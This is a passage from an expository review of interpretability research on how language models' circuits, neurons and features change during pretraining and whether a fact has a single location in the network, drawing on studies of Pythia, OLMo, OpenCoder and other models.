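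The heads kept changing function after the models had learned the tasks. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Head 9 of layer 5, which continued sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", lost that function near the end of training, just as head 0 of layer 11 gained it. The model's performance stayed about the same throughout.

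To test whether the method of solving the names task had also changed, Tigges and colleagues divided it into three steps. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others pass this on, and a last group copies "Mary" and lowers the score of "John". At each checkpoint, the researchers selected the heads then performing each step and measured how much of the relevant effect depended on them. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, with no sudden shifts when individual heads changed. This supports the view that the model kept using the same three steps, although the researchers selected the heads anew each time.

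Set overlap between circuits at different checkpoints was higher and steadier in larger models. In the pronoun task, however, the circuit sometimes changed considerably even late in training. Recall circuits may not settle early either, though one task is weak evidence.

### The same ability in ten training runs

A single training run can't show whether such replacements are typical. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B and in ten runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds. Their prompts put another noun between subject and verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet". By step 2,000, or about 4 billion tokens, the ten runs had a median accuracy of 96.9%, which fell to 91.7% by the end of training.

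They judged a group of components by the gap $G$, the average log-ratio of the right verb's probability to the wrong one's. Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when the group's activations are set to their averages. Sufficiency tests whether activations from the "key" sentence, inserted into the "keys" sentence, make the model prefer "is":

$$\mathrm{Nec} = \frac{G - G_{\text{averaged}}}{G}, \qquad \mathrm{Suff} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G - G_{\text{other}}}$$

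Here $G_{\text{other}}$ is the gap when the model reads the other sentence from the start. In the final Pythia-1B, the gap is 3.48 for one sentence and −3.48 for the other. Averaging the activations of one attention head and 18 neurons lowers the gap of 3.48 to 0.76, so this circuit is 78% necessary. Swapping the activations changes the gap to −2.29, so the circuit is 83% sufficient.

Yao and colleagues then estimated how many neurons at the subject a group needs to be at least 50% necessary and sufficient. In Pythia-1B, the number was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. All 21 neurons from step 18,000 were among the earlier 42, 20 of them were among the later 41, and 18 were still in the group at the end. Across the runs of Pythia-410M, a median of 85% of the neurons in each run's smallest group were in the group at every checkpoint after step 8,000.

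The attention heads were less stable. At first, two heads in layer 15 of Pythia-1B carried the subject's number to the verb, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. None of the 11 models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. Path patching, which tests the effect of one component through another, showed that many neurons first sent information through a layer-15 head and later through the one in layer 13.

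In this case the neurons outlasted the heads, but in OLMo-7B most heads in the recall circuits stay active while the top-ranked neurons are largely replaced. So turnover isn't necessarily higher among smaller components. It also depends on how researchers select them, and a few dozen neurons with strong causal effects may be a more stable group than the top 1% of all neurons.

Two of the ten runs had sudden increases in training loss, at around steps 83,000 and 123,000. The number of neurons needed for agreement rebounded sharply at the same points. Someone who studied only one of those runs might have mistaken the rebound for a normal stage of training.

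### A noise floor for neurons

Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, measured turnover against an explicit noise floor in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. The abilities studied correspond to 169 Python constructs, such as the `for` loop and the function `len`. The 35 checkpoints run from 4.19 billion to 2.03 trillion training tokens, at a constant learning rate. The first 20 are 1,000 steps apart, and each later checkpoint was trained on 1.25 times as many tokens as the one before.

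For each construct, Wilam measured how much more strongly each of the model's 147,456 feed-forward neurons responded to a token in its grammatical role than to the same token elsewhere, such as "for" in a loop rather than in a comment. The 5% of neurons with the largest difference (7,373) are the construct's carriers. Carriers are thus selected for their response to the construct, whereas fact neurons are selected for their estimated effect on the answer.

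The noise floor comes from comparing the carriers found with two sets of prompts that have the same eight basic structures but different surrounding code. At a single trained checkpoint, about 84% of the carriers found with one set are also found with the other, compared with 5% for two random sets of carriers. About 16% of carriers therefore appear to change even when the model hasn't. The true floor may be somewhat higher, because different basic structures would add variation.

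The loss settled first. Wilam could measure it only for the 16 constructs whose grammar determines what comes next, such as the colon after `for x in y`. Between 4.19 and 84 billion tokens, the loss fell in 15 of 24 measurement series, stayed flat in six and rose in three. Over the remaining 96% of training, it stayed flat in 20 and rose in four.

Meanwhile, the model came to rely more on the current carriers. Removing them raised the loss by more than removing a random set of the same size did. The median difference was 0.06 nats at 4.19 billion tokens, 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at the end. An extra 0.40 nats of loss lowers the probability of the right token by about a third. The growth after 84 billion tokens is uncertain, because the 95% intervals for the last two figures, 0.03 to 0.66 and 0.10 to 0.70, largely overlap. For eight of the 16 constructs, removing the carriers raised the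 loss more than removing any of the 320 random sets did, both at 84 billion tokens and at the end.

The carrier sets never stabilized for any of the 169 constructs. The table gives the median share of carriers replaced between two checkpoints, after subtracting the noise floor.

| Distance between checkpoints | Early reading | Late reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 54%, from 4 billion tokens | 19%, near 84 billion tokens |
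| 20,000 to 30,000 steps | 40%, from 84 billion tokens | 30%, near the end |
| 50,000 to 100,000 steps | 53%, from 84 billion tokens | 35%, near the end |

Turnover slows at every distance but remains well above the noise. Late in training, about half of the carriers remain after 50,000 to 100,000 steps, with the noise included. In OLMo-7B, only about a tenth of the top fact neurons remain after what is probably a similar interval. The models and methods differ too much to establish that facts move faster, and measurement error could account for part of the gap.

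Wilam also ran a cross-checkpoint ablation, which the work on fact neurons lacks. Removing from the final model the carriers identified at 84 billion tokens raised the loss by a median of 0.14 nats more than removing a random set (interval −0.01 to 0.42). Only 14% of those carriers were still among the carriers identified in the final model. Removing the old set had a smaller effect than removing the current one for 11 of the 14 constructs tested, so much of the function had moved to other neurons, but the interval is too wide to establish that the old set had become useless.

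Many neurons that leave a set come back. Of 18 million departures between neighbouring checkpoints, 57% ended in a return to the same construct's set, compared with 17% for matched neurons outside the set at the same time. Half of the returning neurons came back within 10,000 steps. The higher rate is partly expected, because a neuron that has just left is often still close to the 5% cutoff. But 92.5% of the departures involved a fall in response larger than the difference between the two prompt sets, and those neurons also returned at about three times the matched rate.

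For 167 constructs, the set at every checkpoint was most similar to the set at a neighbouring checkpoint, so the sets as a whole did not return to an earlier state. Wilam concludes that each construct has a lasting pool of suitable neurons and that the model uses a changing sample of them. If facts had such pools, a neuron missing from the top 1% at one checkpoint might still be available for recall later.

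### Would the method have detected an end to the turnover?

Wilam expected most carrier sets to settle and chose the test for this in advance. The original rule counted a set as settled once it kept at least 70% of its members between one checkpoint and a later one, and kept doing so until the end. By this rule, 12 constructs appeared to settle at 1.527 trillion tokens.

The apparent settling came from the spacing of the checkpoints. The rule compared each checkpoint with a later one trained on 1.25 to 2 times as many tokens, but near the end of training only ratios close to 1.25 were possible. Starting from the same checkpoint, one construct kept 61% of its carriers at a ratio of 1.56 and 72% at 1.25, and only the 72% passed the threshold.

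Wider spacing between checkpoints can also make turnover appear to speed up, as it may have done for the fact neurons in OLMo-7B. In OpenCoder, turnover slowed over training when measured across any fixed number of steps. But the share of carriers kept between neighbouring checkpoints fell from 66% at around 70 billion tokens to 49% near the end, because the gap between checkpoints grew from 1,000 to 91,000 steps. Dividing turnover by the number of steps doesn't correct for this, because the two aren't proportional. Wilam found that an earlier analysis had done this and wrongly concluded that the rate of change was roughly constant.

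The corrected rule requires the result to hold for different spacings and at later checkpoints. To test whether the rule could detect a real end to turnover, Wilam altered the measured curves so that turnover stopped at a known point in training, then added noise taken from other constructs. Wilam applied the rule to 338 such curves for each stopping point and type of stop. The rule detected more than 99% of abrupt stops from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens. It also detected more than 99% of gradual stops up to 500 billion tokens, but none at 1 trillion or later. It produced no false detections on 338 unaltered curves.

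The absence of any settled construct is therefore evidence against an abrupt stop, which would almost certainly have been visible. However, a gradual stop in the last three quarters of training could have gone unnoticed.

In a separate branch of the training run, which covers 1.57 to 1.67 trillion tokens, the learning rate falls. Over equal numbers of steps, turnover was slower in this branch than in the main run for all 169 constructs. But the developers also changed the mix of training data when they began lowering the rate, so either change could be responsible. The last interval in the OLMo-7B record has the same problem. Wilam proposes training one model twice on the same corpus, once with a constant rate and once with a falling one.

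### Why neurons might keep changing

Neuroscientists have observed that the neurons responding to a smell can change over days or weeks while an animal still recognizes it. They call this representational drift. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) derives how similar drift could occur in an artificial network after it has learned its task.

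Their network has no nonlinear function. One matrix $U$ turns the input into hidden activations, and a second matrix $W$ turns those into the output:

$$\hat{y} = WUx = (WQ)(Q^{-1}U)x$$

Here $Q$ can be any rotation. Suppose an input activates only the first of two hidden units, and $W$ reads the answer from that unit. Rotating both matrices by 90 degrees makes the input activate the second unit and $W$ read from it, so the output is the same. The network therefore has a continuous range of equally good solutions that use different neurons.

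Noise in training moves it along this range. Each example pushes the weights slightly away from the best solutions, because one example is never fully representative of the data. Later updates pull the weights back, but not to exactly the same point. The errors away from the range stay small because training corrects them, while nothing corrects the movement along it, which accumulates as a random walk. For inputs with no preferred direction, the rate of this walk is

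$$D = \frac{\eta^3\gamma^4}{16(1-\gamma)}(n-1)(n+2)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\gamma$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, and $n$ is the number of input dimensions. Halving the learning rate cuts the drift to an eighth. In this model there is no drift at all without the penalty. The theory also predicts that frequent inputs drift more slowly. When one input makes up half of the training examples, the formula for large networks gives it a drift rate about 46% of that of the others.

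Pashakhanloo and Koulakov confirmed the formulas in simulations of small linear networks. They expect drift to occur in nonlinear networks too, but leave that to later work. A language model's feed-forward neurons can't rotate freely into one another, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The theory would apply to a language model only if the model had other ways to do the same job with different neurons.

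The OpenCoder results only partly match the theory. More frequent constructs did not turn over more slowly at any checkpoint. Turnover also slowed while the learning rate was constant, whereas a free random walk on a fixed range of solutions should continue at a steady pace. Some of the change had a consistent direction. Twelve Python keywords have one token when indented and another when not, and for all 12, the carriers of the two tokens became more alike. For `for`, the shared portion rose from 44% to 59% of the maximum that the noise allows.

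Measurements of the weights support the idea of noisy movement within limits. If a weight took $D$ independent steps of size $\eta$, it would typically end up $\eta\sqrt{D}$ from its starting point. At OpenCoder's learning rate of 0.0003, that distance would be about 0.047 after 25,000 steps. Over intervals of 20,000 to 30,000 steps, weights in the middle layer that Wilam examined moved 65% as far as this estimate early in training and 30% as far late in training, as successive steps increasingly cancelled each other out.

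The estimate assumes a common type of training algorithm because OpenCoder's developers did not publish theirs. This assumption affects the percentages more than the decline between them. The weights of a construct's carriers also moved about as far as those of random neurons in the layer, so the movement wasn't specific to the construct. More fundamentally, distance alone doesn't show whether the weights moved in directions that leave the loss unchanged, which is the theory's central claim.

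Wilam favours an account in which noise moves the model among equivalent implementations, within bounds that tighten as training continues. This account is consistent with the return of some neurons, but Wilam wrote it after the results were known, and it doesn't explain why the bounds tighten. Continued learning may also contribute to the movement, because the model's overall loss was still falling. Carriers changed slightly more for constructs whose neighbours were gaining neurons, but the correlation was only 0.09.

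### Features that outlast their neurons

Other researchers track learned features instead of individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each of a model's internal vectors as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. A feature is one of these directions together with the pattern of tokens that activates it, and many neurons can contribute to a single feature.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used a crosscoder, which learns one shared list of features for several checkpoints. They applied it to the middle layer of three models of about a billion parameters, from the Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM families. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would harm subject-verb agreement at each checkpoint, then divided each estimate by the total across checkpoints. A feature that mattered equally at three checkpoints would score one third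 at each.

Bayazit and colleagues found that features important for agreement in Pythia-1B after 4 billion tokens tended to be important after 286 billion too. But some mattered mainly at one of the two checkpoints, even though accuracy was similar. For example, a feature for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", scored 0.18 at 4 billion tokens and 0.82 at 286 billion. Each crosscoder covered only two or three checkpoints, so they could not tell whether a shared feature had disappeared and returned in between.

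Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They matched features between checkpoints by the tokens that activated them, requiring a correlation of at least 0.5. They found 51 persistent features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger. Most were already present at step 1,000. Removing these features together raised the loss by 0.90 nats in the smaller model and 0.52 in the larger.

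The persistent features kept responding to much the same tokens, but their directions in the model's vectors changed a lot after step 1,000. When Stecher and colleagues gave the final features their directions from step 1,000, the loss in the smaller model rose by 0.96 nats, about as much as when they removed the features. A crosscoder can also treat a feature as the same when its direction changes, because each shared feature has one activation pattern but a separate direction for each checkpoint.

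A feature can keep its direction while its neurons change. Suppose neurons A, B, C and D each add one unit in the direction for "plural", and at a later checkpoint C, D, E and F do so instead. The total is four units both times, so later layers receive the same signal, although the two groups of neurons have a set overlap of only 0.33. Similarly, in Wilam's data, a linear probe identified the constructs almost perfectly at each of the three trained checkpoints where it was tested, despite the turnover among carriers.

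However, the persistent features are a poor guide to individual facts. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the features that activated most broadly at step 1,000 lasted to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest. Stecher and colleagues also counted a feature as active only if it responded to at least 0.5% of tokens, which would exclude almost any feature specific to Canada. Nearly all the damage in the smaller model came from removing 19 features that mostly respond to fragments of characters and similar material. Removing the other 32, which had clearer meanings, had no measurable effect.

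### What would have to hold for facts

The results on replaced heads apply to recall only if one extraction head can take over from another. It is easy to imagine one name mover replacing another, because name movers copy a word already in the prompt and can use the same operation for any name. Some extraction heads, however, store subject-answer pairs in their weights. A replacement would have to learn those pairs, or the feed-forward blocks would have to supply the missing information. Relation heads may be easier to replace than heads that store particular facts.

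The results on neurons would apply to factual recall only if many different neurons could carry a given fact. Thousands of neurons respond to a Python construct, whereas removing a few hundred well-chosen neurons nearly eliminates correct recall in Llama-7B. Many other neurons could still take over during training, when there is time for them to do so, but the removal result is a reason to test whether they can.

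Frequency may matter more for facts than it did for code. Python constructs appear constantly in a code corpus, but a rare fact may appear only a few times in a hundred billion tokens. Between those appearances, little in training would correct a change that damaged the model's memory of the fact, so noise could erase it instead of moving it to other neurons. The lack of a frequency effect among Python constructs doesn't rule this out, because none of them is likely to be as rare as an obscure fact.

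A comparable study of facts would need to follow facts that the model already recalls reliably. It would also need two sets of equivalent prompts for each fact, comparisons at fixed distances and cross-checkpoint ablations. It should measure neurons at both the subject's last token and the end of the prompt, because enrichment and extraction could change at different rates.

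## Whether one fact has one location

Suppose that two groups of neurons in a model, A and B, can each supply "Ottawa" as the capital of Canada. The prompt "The capital of Canada is" draws on group A at one checkpoint and group B at a later one. The two groups share no neurons, so the fact appears to have moved. But group A may still be able to supply the answer, and may do so when the question is phrased differently. In that case, training has changed which group the prompt draws on, but group A still encodes the fact. Comparing checkpoints with one prompt per fact can't distinguish this from relocation in the strict sense, in which group A loses the fact.

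### One fact in six question formats

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether a model that learns a fact in one question format learns it in others at the same time. They used 230 facts, 46 from each of five relations: capitals, official languages, the countries of landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments. The six formats, each with ten wordings, were a sentence to complete, a blank to fill in, an open question, a standard multiple-choice question, a multiple-choice question that asks for the wrong answer ("What is NOT the capital city of France?") and a statement to judge true or false.

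The study covers 105 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. A hundred come from the main stage of pretraining, about 14,000 steps apart. Two come from the ends of the later pretraining stages, and three from post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions. A fact counts as known in a format when the average probability of the right answer's first token is above 0.6, after rescaling so that chance is 0. The model counts as competent in a format once at least a quarter of the facts in that format meet this threshold.

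If every format drew on the same store, a fact known in one format should be available in any other format in which the model is competent. Elhelo and colleagues call this the co-emergence hypothesis:

$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar{t}),\ E(\cdot,t)\big)$$

Here $E(f,t)$ is the step at which fact $f$ becomes known in format $t$, $E(f,\bar{t})$ is the earliest such step for any other format, and $E(\cdot,t)$ is the step at which the model becomes competent in format $t$. OLMo 3 7B became competent in multiple choice at about step 99,000. If it first completes "The capital city of France is" reliably at step 113,000, it should also pick Paris from a list by then, because that is the later of the two steps. First picking Paris at step 155,000 would violate the hypothesis.

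The 230 facts and six formats give 1,380 cases. Elhelo and colleagues excluded 349 that could not test the prediction, half of them because the format was the first in which the fact appeared. Of the other 1,031 cases, 47.9% violated the hypothesis. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the rate was 50.3%. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 increased the 47.9% rate only slightly, to 49.2%, but lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's rate to 33.5%.

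This is weaker evidence against a single store than it seems. The quarter of facts that make a format count as competent will tend to be those the model knows best. A fact it knows less well may pass the threshold later in a demanding format than in an easy one, even if both formats use the same store. Another of the study's results fits this explanation. Facts that the model could already produce in an answer appeared on time in other formats in 40 to 90% of cases, depending on the formats, compared with 3 to 42% for facts it could only choose or judge. Both ranges exclude true-or-false statements as the second format. Elhelo and colleagues suggest that choosing an answer requires less knowledge of a fact than producing it.

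Their second test allows for such differences in strength. It divides the logarithm of the right answer's rescaled probability into several parts:

$$\log q_{f,t,w} = m + F_f + T_t + I_{f,t} + e_{f,t,w}$$

Here $q_{f,t,w}$ is that probability for wording $w$, $m$ is the overall average, $F_f$ is how well the model knows the fact, $T_t$ is how easy the format is, and $e_{f,t,w}$ is the variation between wordings. The interaction $I_{f,t}$ is the part that depends on the particular combination of fact and format, and it should be zero if all formats use one store. The test rejected a zero interaction at every checkpoint. The table gives each part's share of the variance. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the interaction's share once differences between formats are left out.

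| Checkpoint | Format | Fact | Interaction | Wording | Interaction without format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About step 14,000 | 84% | 3% | 4% | 9% | 25% |
| End of main stage | 60% | 10% | 10% | 19% | 26% |
| End of pretraining | 12% | 22% | 18% | 48% | 20% |
| After post-training | 3% | 35% | 23% | 39% | 24% |

The interaction grows from 4% to 23%, but more than half of that growth comes after the main stage, and the last column shows no growth. Differences between formats account for most of the variance while the model can't yet handle any of the formats well. As those differences shrink, every other share can rise. So the figures don't show that facts become more closely tied to formats during training.

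A single store can also produce an interaction because probabilities can't exceed 1. In an easy format, the model may give nearly full probability to both a well-known fact and a less familiar one, leaving little gap between them, while a hard format leaves a larger gap. The size of the gap then depends on the format even if both formats use the same store.

The same question applies to a fact that a model knows in several languages. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,197 facts in 12 languages through OLMo-7B checkpoints up to about 1.7 trillion tokens. Accuracy in English reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and then hardly rose, while most other languages remained far behind. If the model knew a fact in another language, it almost always knew it in English too. How often a fact appeared in the training data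 predicted recall well, but the model also knew some facts in languages where they were rare. Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute these to transfer from English, mostly early in training. Many of them belong to relations with few possible answers, such as continents and religions, so the model may have guessed some correctly. The study measured only the model's answers, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the same neurons for a fact in two languages.

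### Separate parts for separate formats

To look inside the network, Elhelo and colleagues turned to finished models: instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and of Google's Gemma 2, with 9 and 27 billion. For each combination of fact and format, they trained a mask, which selects a small set of attention heads and feed-forward neurons. Training the mask minimizes a sum of four penalties:

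$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spar}}$$

The first penalty is for necessity. Zeroing the selected parts should leave the model no more likely than chance to give the right answer. For sufficiency, Elhelo and colleagues replace "France" in the prompt with a placeholder such as "xx" and restore only the selected parts to their original activations, which should bring back "Paris". The specificity penalty applies when either intervention affects other facts in the same format or the same fact in other formats. The last penalty keeps the selection small. They then tested each mask on wordings not used to train it.

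For official languages in OLMo 2 7B, zeroing the selected parts cut accuracy in the intended format by 29 to 89%, depending on the format, and changed accuracy elsewhere by at most 8%. Restoring them recovered 69 to 102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholder. In the largest Gemma model, zeroing cut accuracy by 10 to 93% in the intended format and by at most 2% elsewhere.

Elhelo and colleagues at first required the masks for one fact to have no parts in common. When they dropped this requirement, the average set overlap between formats was still only 0.05 for neurons and 0.006 for heads. At an overlap of 0.05, two masks of equal size share about a tenth of their neurons, while random sets from the same layers share under 1%.

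In their view, these results rule out a shared store that each format reads in its own way. Removing the store would damage the fact in every format, and removing a format's reading mechanism would damage every fact in that format. But the specificity penalty steers the search away from both kinds of damage, so the search would avoid a shared store even if one existed. The masks show that each format depends on some parts that matter little to the others, but not how much of recall the formats share. Searching for parts whose removal damages a fact in all formats could help establish that.

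A model can also use several of these sets to answer one question. On the landmark facts in Gemma 2 9B, removing the parts selected for the question's own format cut accuracy by 20 to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12 to 30% when it reasoned step by step first. Removing parts selected for another format cut accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11 to 31% for step-by-step ones.

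All the masks come from finished models, and the record of when facts appear comes from a different model, OLMo 3. It is therefore an inference that separate encodings form at different times during pretraining. Testing this is feasible but would take a lot of computation. Training the masks took about five GPU hours per fact, so 20 facts at ten checkpoints would take about 1,000 hours. A study of OLMo 3 7B would have to leave out true-or-false statements, because the model becomes competent at them only at the end of pretraining. The study could remove from a later checkpoint the parts that the masks selected at an early one, then ask for the fact in several formats. If the original format no longer depended on those parts but another format did, the route to the fact would have changed without the model losing the fact.

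### Different wordings, different layers and neurons

Even within one format, the measured location can depend on the wording. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) applied causal tracing to GPT-2 XL's knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They measured its location as layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Two wordings of a fact about the Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14.

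These are a few examples from a demonstration of a software tool, so they don't show how large the effect usually is. But a range of eight layers is a sixth of the network, and the weights were the same throughout. If the layer traced for a single fact shifted by that much between checkpoints, an experimenter would first have to rule out that the new checkpoint responds differently to the wording.

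Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, found a similar problem at the level of feed-forward neurons. They identified the important neurons separately for several rewordings of each fact, then calculated a consistency score:

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\text{neurons found for more than one rewording}}{\text{neurons found for any rewording}}$$

For two rewordings of a fact, the score is the overlap between their sets of neurons. In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts counted as inconsistent under all three methods of finding the neurons, and their average score was about 0.03. The percentage depends on the cutoff, but even the facts classed as consistent averaged less than 0.2.

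The low scores could reflect poor methods of finding neurons, so Chen and colleagues also zeroed the weights of the neurons found for one wording. For inconsistent facts, this erasure scored 0.34 out of 1 on that wording and 0.04 on the rewordings. For consistent facts, it scored 0.28 and 0.30. The neurons therefore affected the wording they were found for, which would be unlikely if the selection were mostly noise. Zeroing the neurons found for all the wordings of an inconsistent fact raised the score on rewordings to 0.40, but it also roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

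Chen and colleagues conclude that such neurons belong to a particular query rather than to the fact, and that attention selects among them. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) also cites earlier work in which separate subsets of neurons could each express the same fact. This suggests another possible explanation for the neuron turnover in OLMo-7B, where the top-ranked sets at neighbouring checkpoints overlapped by only 5 to 10%. Attention may have come to select different neurons for the same test prompts.

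### Why a successful edit doesn't establish a location

Researchers often check a proposed location by editing the weights there. If the answer changes, they take this as evidence that those weights held the fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J knows. They used causal tracing to measure how much each fact depended on each layer, then edited the feed-forward blocks of nine layers, one at a time. Their main editing method was ROME, which Meng and colleagues had introduced along with causal tracing. ROME changes one matrix so that the subject's vector leads to a new answer.

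Hase and colleagues found little correlation between edit success and the tracing effect, though success should have risen with the effect if edits worked best where the model stored the fact. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the editing method's default, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

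Edits achieved more than 96% of the possible change at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the result was similar for other editing methods and for other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

Hase and colleagues hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had made a similar conjecture about the middle feed-forward blocks. Successful edits are not direct evidence for this idea, because an edit may override the stored fact without replacing it.

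In an example from Benz and colleagues, an edited fact seems to have taken a different route through GPT-2 XL from the one the model had learned. For the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", the unedited model has "South" (the start of "South Africa") as its top candidate from layer 42. After they edited layer 17 to make the answer "Germany", the new answer was already the top candidate at layer 24.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe a case where the best possible edits at random locations changed a model's behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model. So successfully editing a fact at layer 6 in one checkpoint and at layer 12 in the next would not establish that the fact had moved. According to Hase and colleagues, causal tracing and editing measure different things. Causal tracing shows where the model's internal vectors carry information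 about the answer, but it doesn't identify the weights that store it.

### Compensation for missing parts

Removing a component, or ablation, tests more directly what a prediction depends on, but other parts of the network may change their output in response. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They removed one whole attention layer or feed-forward block at a time by replacing its output with what it produced on other prompts. When they removed an important attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the answer. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. This compensation, called self-repair, was strongest in the middle layers, where the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

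Suppose a layer adds 10 points to the score of "Ottawa". If the rest of the model compensates for 20% of the loss when the layer is removed, removing it lowers the score by 8 points. If compensation rises to 70% by a later checkpoint, removing the layer lowers the score by only 3 points, although the layer contributes as much as before. An experimenter who relied on ablation alone would conclude that the layer had lost most of its role.

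Self-repair doesn't always mean that the model has a second copy of the fact. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from feed-forward blocks lowering the answer's logit less than usual. They ablated whole layers, so they couldn't tell which heads compensated in the other cases.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for individual heads in Pythia-1B and other models, using a million tokens of ordinary text for Pythia. Many heads in the later layers showed it, but the repair was incomplete. In OLMoE, removing ten heads became less harmful as training went on. Stronger self-repair would produce that result even if the number of heads that normally take part stayed the same.

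Attribution scores don't trigger compensation, because computing them doesn't remove any component. However, they give little credit to a backup that becomes active only when another component fails. An experimenter could measure a component's attribution score and the effect of ablating it at each checkpoint. A stable score with a shrinking ablation effect would point to stronger compensation, while a fall in both would be better evidence that the component had lost its role.

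McGrath and colleagues conjecture that backups exist because training occasionally damages components, which would favour networks that can withstand the damage. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, can't explain the backups in Chinchilla, because that model was trained without it. If the conjecture is right, backups could also help a fact survive the replacement of heads during pretraining, but nobody has tested this.

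### What can still be localized

Some parts of recall seem to stay in the same location when the wording changes. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that recognize a subject rather than retrieve a fact about it. For each of 200 well-known entities, mostly people and places, they found the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently at the last token of the name across prompts about different attributes. In Qwen2.5 7B, this neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of the entities. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, and the results were similar for an acronym and for the name of Paris in several languages.

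Yona and colleagues then multiplied the Obama neuron's activation by −3. Recall of facts about Obama fell to 12% of its normal level, while recall about Donald Trump hardly changed. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test. In another test, they replaced the name in a question with "X" and activated the entity's neuron there. The right answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of 109 questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron.

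Reversing a neuron's contribution is harsher than removing it, and Yona and colleagues tuned the activation strength for each entity. The causal results were also weaker in the other six models, which include OLMo-7B. Still, the results suggest how one fact could have both a fixed location and several variable ones. The model may recognize Canada in the same place regardless of the question, then retrieve "Ottawa" using different parts for different formats. Elhelo and colleagues' masks would tend to exclude a neuron that recognizes Canada, because removing it would damage the fact in every format.

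Claims about regions are also safer than claims about single layers. Benz and colleagues note that their traces tended to converge on a similar part of the network, though the exact layer varied. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing has helped reveal the role of early and middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token.

Averaging over many facts makes the estimate steadier still. The three Eiffel Tower results have a standard deviation of four layers. If every fact varied by that much independently, the average over $n$ facts would have a standard error of

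$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which is 0.4 layers for 100 facts and 0.13 for 1,000. Facts that share a template don't vary independently, though, because its wording may push all of them in the same direction. Hakimi and colleagues used one template per relation, so including more facts from the same relation would not have removed this effect. An average also can't follow individual facts. If half of them moved up four layers between two checkpoints and the other half moved down four, the average would stay exactly where it was.

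## Training from scratch on invented biographies

The text used to pretrain a public model repeats the same fact in many wordings, and researchers can only estimate how often. Researchers who train a small model from scratch on invented facts know which facts its training text contains, how often each appears and in what words. They can also stop training at any step, alter part of the network and continue. Such experiments suggest that the attention patterns used to recall facts form before the model has stored many facts. They also show that the wording of the training text affects whether a model can recall a fact from the subject's name alone.

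### A population of invented people

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a model on biographies of 64,000 invented people, using a method adapted from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2023). Each person has a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. A program draws the attributes independently, so a person's birthplace doesn't help predict their employer.

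A biography consists of six sentences in random order, one for each attribute. Every sentence repeats the person's name and indicates the attribute before giving its value. The model's loss on the value measures recall, because by then the model has all the information it needs except the fact itself. Each attribute has 25 sentence templates. For each person, the researchers used 20 in training and kept the other five for testing, so the model couldn't pass the test by repeating a memorized sentence.

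The researchers compared the model's loss with that of an ideal model that assigns each value a probability equal to its overall frequency and has no information about any individual. For 200 equally likely universities, this baseline is log 200, or 5.3 nats. Only a loss below the baseline is evidence that the model has learned something about particular people.

The model has 8 layers and 44 million parameters. It trained for 16,000 steps with 128 biographies per step, or about 32 biographies per person in total.

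### General answers first, individual facts later

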